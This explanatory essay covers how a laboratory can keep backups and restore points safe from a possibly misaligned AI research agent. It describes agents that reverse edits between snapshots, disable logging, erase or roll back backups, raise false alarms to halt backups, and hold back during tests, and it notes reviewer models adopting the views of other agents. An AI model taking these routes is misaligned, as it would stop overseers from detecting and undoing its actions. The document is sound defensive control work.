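Nightly snapshots miss any change that is reversed before the next snapshot. For example, the research agent could change a label at 10 a.m., run an experiment using it and change it back at 4 p.m. Software on the same machine could record every change, but an agent with administrator rights could switch it off. Two research systems from the early 2000s instead recorded changes from beneath the operating system.

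Strunk and colleagues (2000) proposed self-securing storage, in which the storage device has its own software and security boundary and treats commands from the computer it serves as possibly hostile. When that computer overwrites or deletes something, the device logs the request and keeps the old version for a guaranteed period. Even someone with full control of the computer can't change this without separate access to the device.

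Storage space limits how much history the device can keep. If the laboratory's device reserves 10 TB for old versions and normal work replaces 200 GB of data a day, it can hold 50 days of history. If the agent starts rewriting 5 TB a day, the space runs out in two days, and the device must either reject new writes or drop old versions early. Rejecting writes is better here because it preserves the history, and staff will notice that work has stopped.

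Dunlap and colleagues (2002) built ReVirt, which records an entire virtual machine from the software layer beneath it. Most of what a computer does follows predictably from its starting state, so ReVirt logs only what doesn't, such as incoming network messages and the exact moments when devices interrupt the processor. With the starting state and this log, an investigator can rerun the machine instruction by instruction, even if an intruder has replaced its operating system.

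This could work even though language models give different answers to the same input. If the model runs on another machine, its replies reach the agent's machine as network messages, so the log would contain them and a rerun would use the original replies. The laboratory could then see exactly when the agent made each change and use that to choose a restore point. But the recording would cover only that machine, not the data store or the scheduler. Exact reruns are also much harder on modern machines, where several processors share the same memory.

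An agent that took over the host could stop a system like ReVirt from recording, but to erase old versions on a self-securing device with its own hardware, it would also need to find a flaw in that device.

### Barriers that fail together

Suppose two barriers protect the laboratory's snapshots, and each has a 1% chance of failing against a misaligned agent. If they fail independently, both fail in one case in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If one stolen password opens both, they can fail together up to 1% of the time, and the second barrier adds no protection.

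Real barriers are usually somewhere in between. The table includes cases where a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, such as an administrator's login that works everywhere.

| Barriers, each failing 1% of the time | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Two, independent | 0.01% |
| Two, with a tenth of failures shared | 0.11% |
| Three, with a tenth of failures shared | 0.10% |
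| Two that always fail together | 1% |

The shared login makes a complete failure about eleven times as likely. Adding a third barrier hardly helps, because the same login opens that one too. The laboratory would gain far more by removing the shared login, which would cut the chance of both barriers failing to about 0.008% (0.009 × 0.009).

Even barriers that share no credentials or software can fail together, because an agent able to break one may also be able to break the other. Suppose nine models in ten would break each barrier 0.1% of the time, while one in ten is much better at finding flaws and would break each barrier 9.1% of the time. On average, each barrier fails 1% of the time, but both fail together about 0.083% of the time, roughly eight times the 0.01% expected if the failures were independent. It therefore helps to use barriers that take different abilities to break. For example,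 skill at finding software flaws doesn't help an agent reach an unplugged disk in a cupboard.

OpenAI drew a similar lesson in August 2026 from the attack on Hugging Face. It concluded that operators should never assume any single control is fully robust, and that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls so that an agent would have to defeat all of them at once. It also advises operators to expect that models may attack the controls. OpenAI now places one set of network restrictions around each sandbox and a separate set around the whole group of machines.

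The 3-2-1 backup rule, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends, doesn't guarantee this kind of independence. The rule is to keep three copies of important files on two types of storage, with one copy off-site. This protects well against fires and broken disks, but James L points out that the rule doesn't require any copy to be offline. The laboratory could follow it exactly and still have three copies that one password can erase.

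### What isolation costs

Isolated restore points take up space, and the agent partly controls how much. Suppose the laboratory's dataset is 2 TB and each nightly snapshot saves only what has changed. Thirty snapshots add 0.6 TB if 1% of the data changes each day, but 60 TB if the agent rewrites the whole dataset daily. If nobody can lift the lock on the snapshots, the laboratory has to pay to store all 60 TB until the lock expires, even if it knows that most of it is useless. A daily limit on how much the agent can write limits this cost.

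Locked snapshots can conflict with privacy law. If a patient has the right to have their records erased, the laboratory can delete them from the live dataset but not from a locked snapshot. Short locks reduce the problem, and so does leaving names out of the dataset. The laboratory could also encrypt each patient's records with a separate key and destroy that key on request, which makes the records unreadable in every snapshot. But losing the keys would then destroy the backups, so the laboratory has to protect the keys as carefully as the snapshots. It could require two people to approve each request and keep a recoverable copy of the key for a few days before erasing it.

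Recovery is also slower. Copying 20 TB back over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 44 hours, and someone may first have to fetch a disk or find a second approver. Most damage will be accidental, and for that the laboratory would rather have a local snapshot it can restore in minutes.

A reasonable arrangement therefore combines several levels of backup. The laboratory could keep frequent snapshots in the data store for everyday mistakes, have a separate cloud account pull a copy each night and lock it for 90 days with no override, and write an offline disk once a month. If the agent destroyed the snapshots in the data store, the laboratory would lose at most a day of work, though restoring the data would be less convenient.

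### Agents that run the backups

Some organisations will want an AI agent to manage their backups, since checking reports and rerunning failed jobs is tedious. Full control of the backup system would put the undo machinery within the agent's reach, but the job doesn't require it. The agent can start extra backups, read the results and propose a restore without being able to delete backups or change how long the system keeps them. The NCSC recommends that a backup service block destructive requests from every user and machine account, including its own backup software.

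Restoring can also destroy good data by replacing it with old data. An agent with permission to restore could remove the laboratory's corrections and bring back its own earlier changes. Hermes reduces this risk by saving the current state before it restores anything, so that the user can reverse the restore. E2B reduces it by creating a new virtual machine from the snapshot and letting the operator decide what to do with the old one. The laboratory could let its backup agent restore into a new location and have a person decide whether to switch to the restored copy.

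The backup agent should not run on the same model as the research agent. Two copies of one model are likely to have the same weaknesses, and METR found that a model reviewing other agents often adopted their point of view. For the same reasons, an AI agent should not count as one of the two people who approve a deletion. Nobody can persuade ordinary software with fixed rules to make an exception.

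### Testing the barriers

Souppaya and colleagues recommend that organisations test whether they can restore their backups and regularly practise the whole recovery plan. In a drill, the laboratory could restore a recent snapshot to a clean machine, run a familiar experiment on it, and time the process. Staff should do this without their usual login system, shared documents or the agent's help, because these may be unavailable in a real incident. *IT Backup* (2023), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, adds that backups should include the settings and installation files of the organisation's software, without which the laboratory might recover its data but be unable to open it.

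An easier check is to compare a random sample of backup files with the originals, as myctrl.tools' *CP-09(01) System Backup* suggests. This won't reveal a label that was already corrupt when the backup ran, so the laboratory should also compare the sample with an older locked copy and investigate any unexplained difference.

The laboratory can test the isolation requirement by making a copy of its backup settings and a restore point that it doesn't need. A staff member then logs in with the agent's credentials and tries to delete the restore point, shorten its retention, cancel the next snapshot, read the encryption key, and remove a colleague's right to restore. Every attempt should fail and raise an alert. The laboratory should repeat the test whenever permissions change. OpenAI warns that gaps often arise from several changes over days or weeks that seem unrelated to one another or to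 security.

This covers only the credentials that the agent holds. To learn what else it could obtain, the laboratory can start a different agent from the same position and ask it to reach a decoy restore point. OpenAI recommends that operators continuously run such tests with their own AI agents. Even if 50 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, and a misaligned agent might hold back if it recognised the test.

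The laboratory also needs to know when a snapshot is missing. It can't rely on the snapshot software to report this, because an agent that stops the software also stops its reports. A separate machine should check every morning that a new snapshot arrived overnight and that its size is plausible, and raise an alarm if either check fails. The NCSC recommends alerts for failed attempts at important changes as well as successful ones. With such alerts, the laboratory can find out that its agent tried to delete a snapshot even when the snapshot is still intact.

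Alerts are useful only if someone acts on them. In June 2026, OpenAI staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. The company now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. The laboratory could adopt the same rule for alerts about its backups.

ANSSI also recommends preparing an emergency button that disconnects the backup system from everything else when operators suspect an attack. This also stops new backups, so the same button should suspend the agent. Otherwise, an agent could stop the backups by setting off a false alarm, then keep working.
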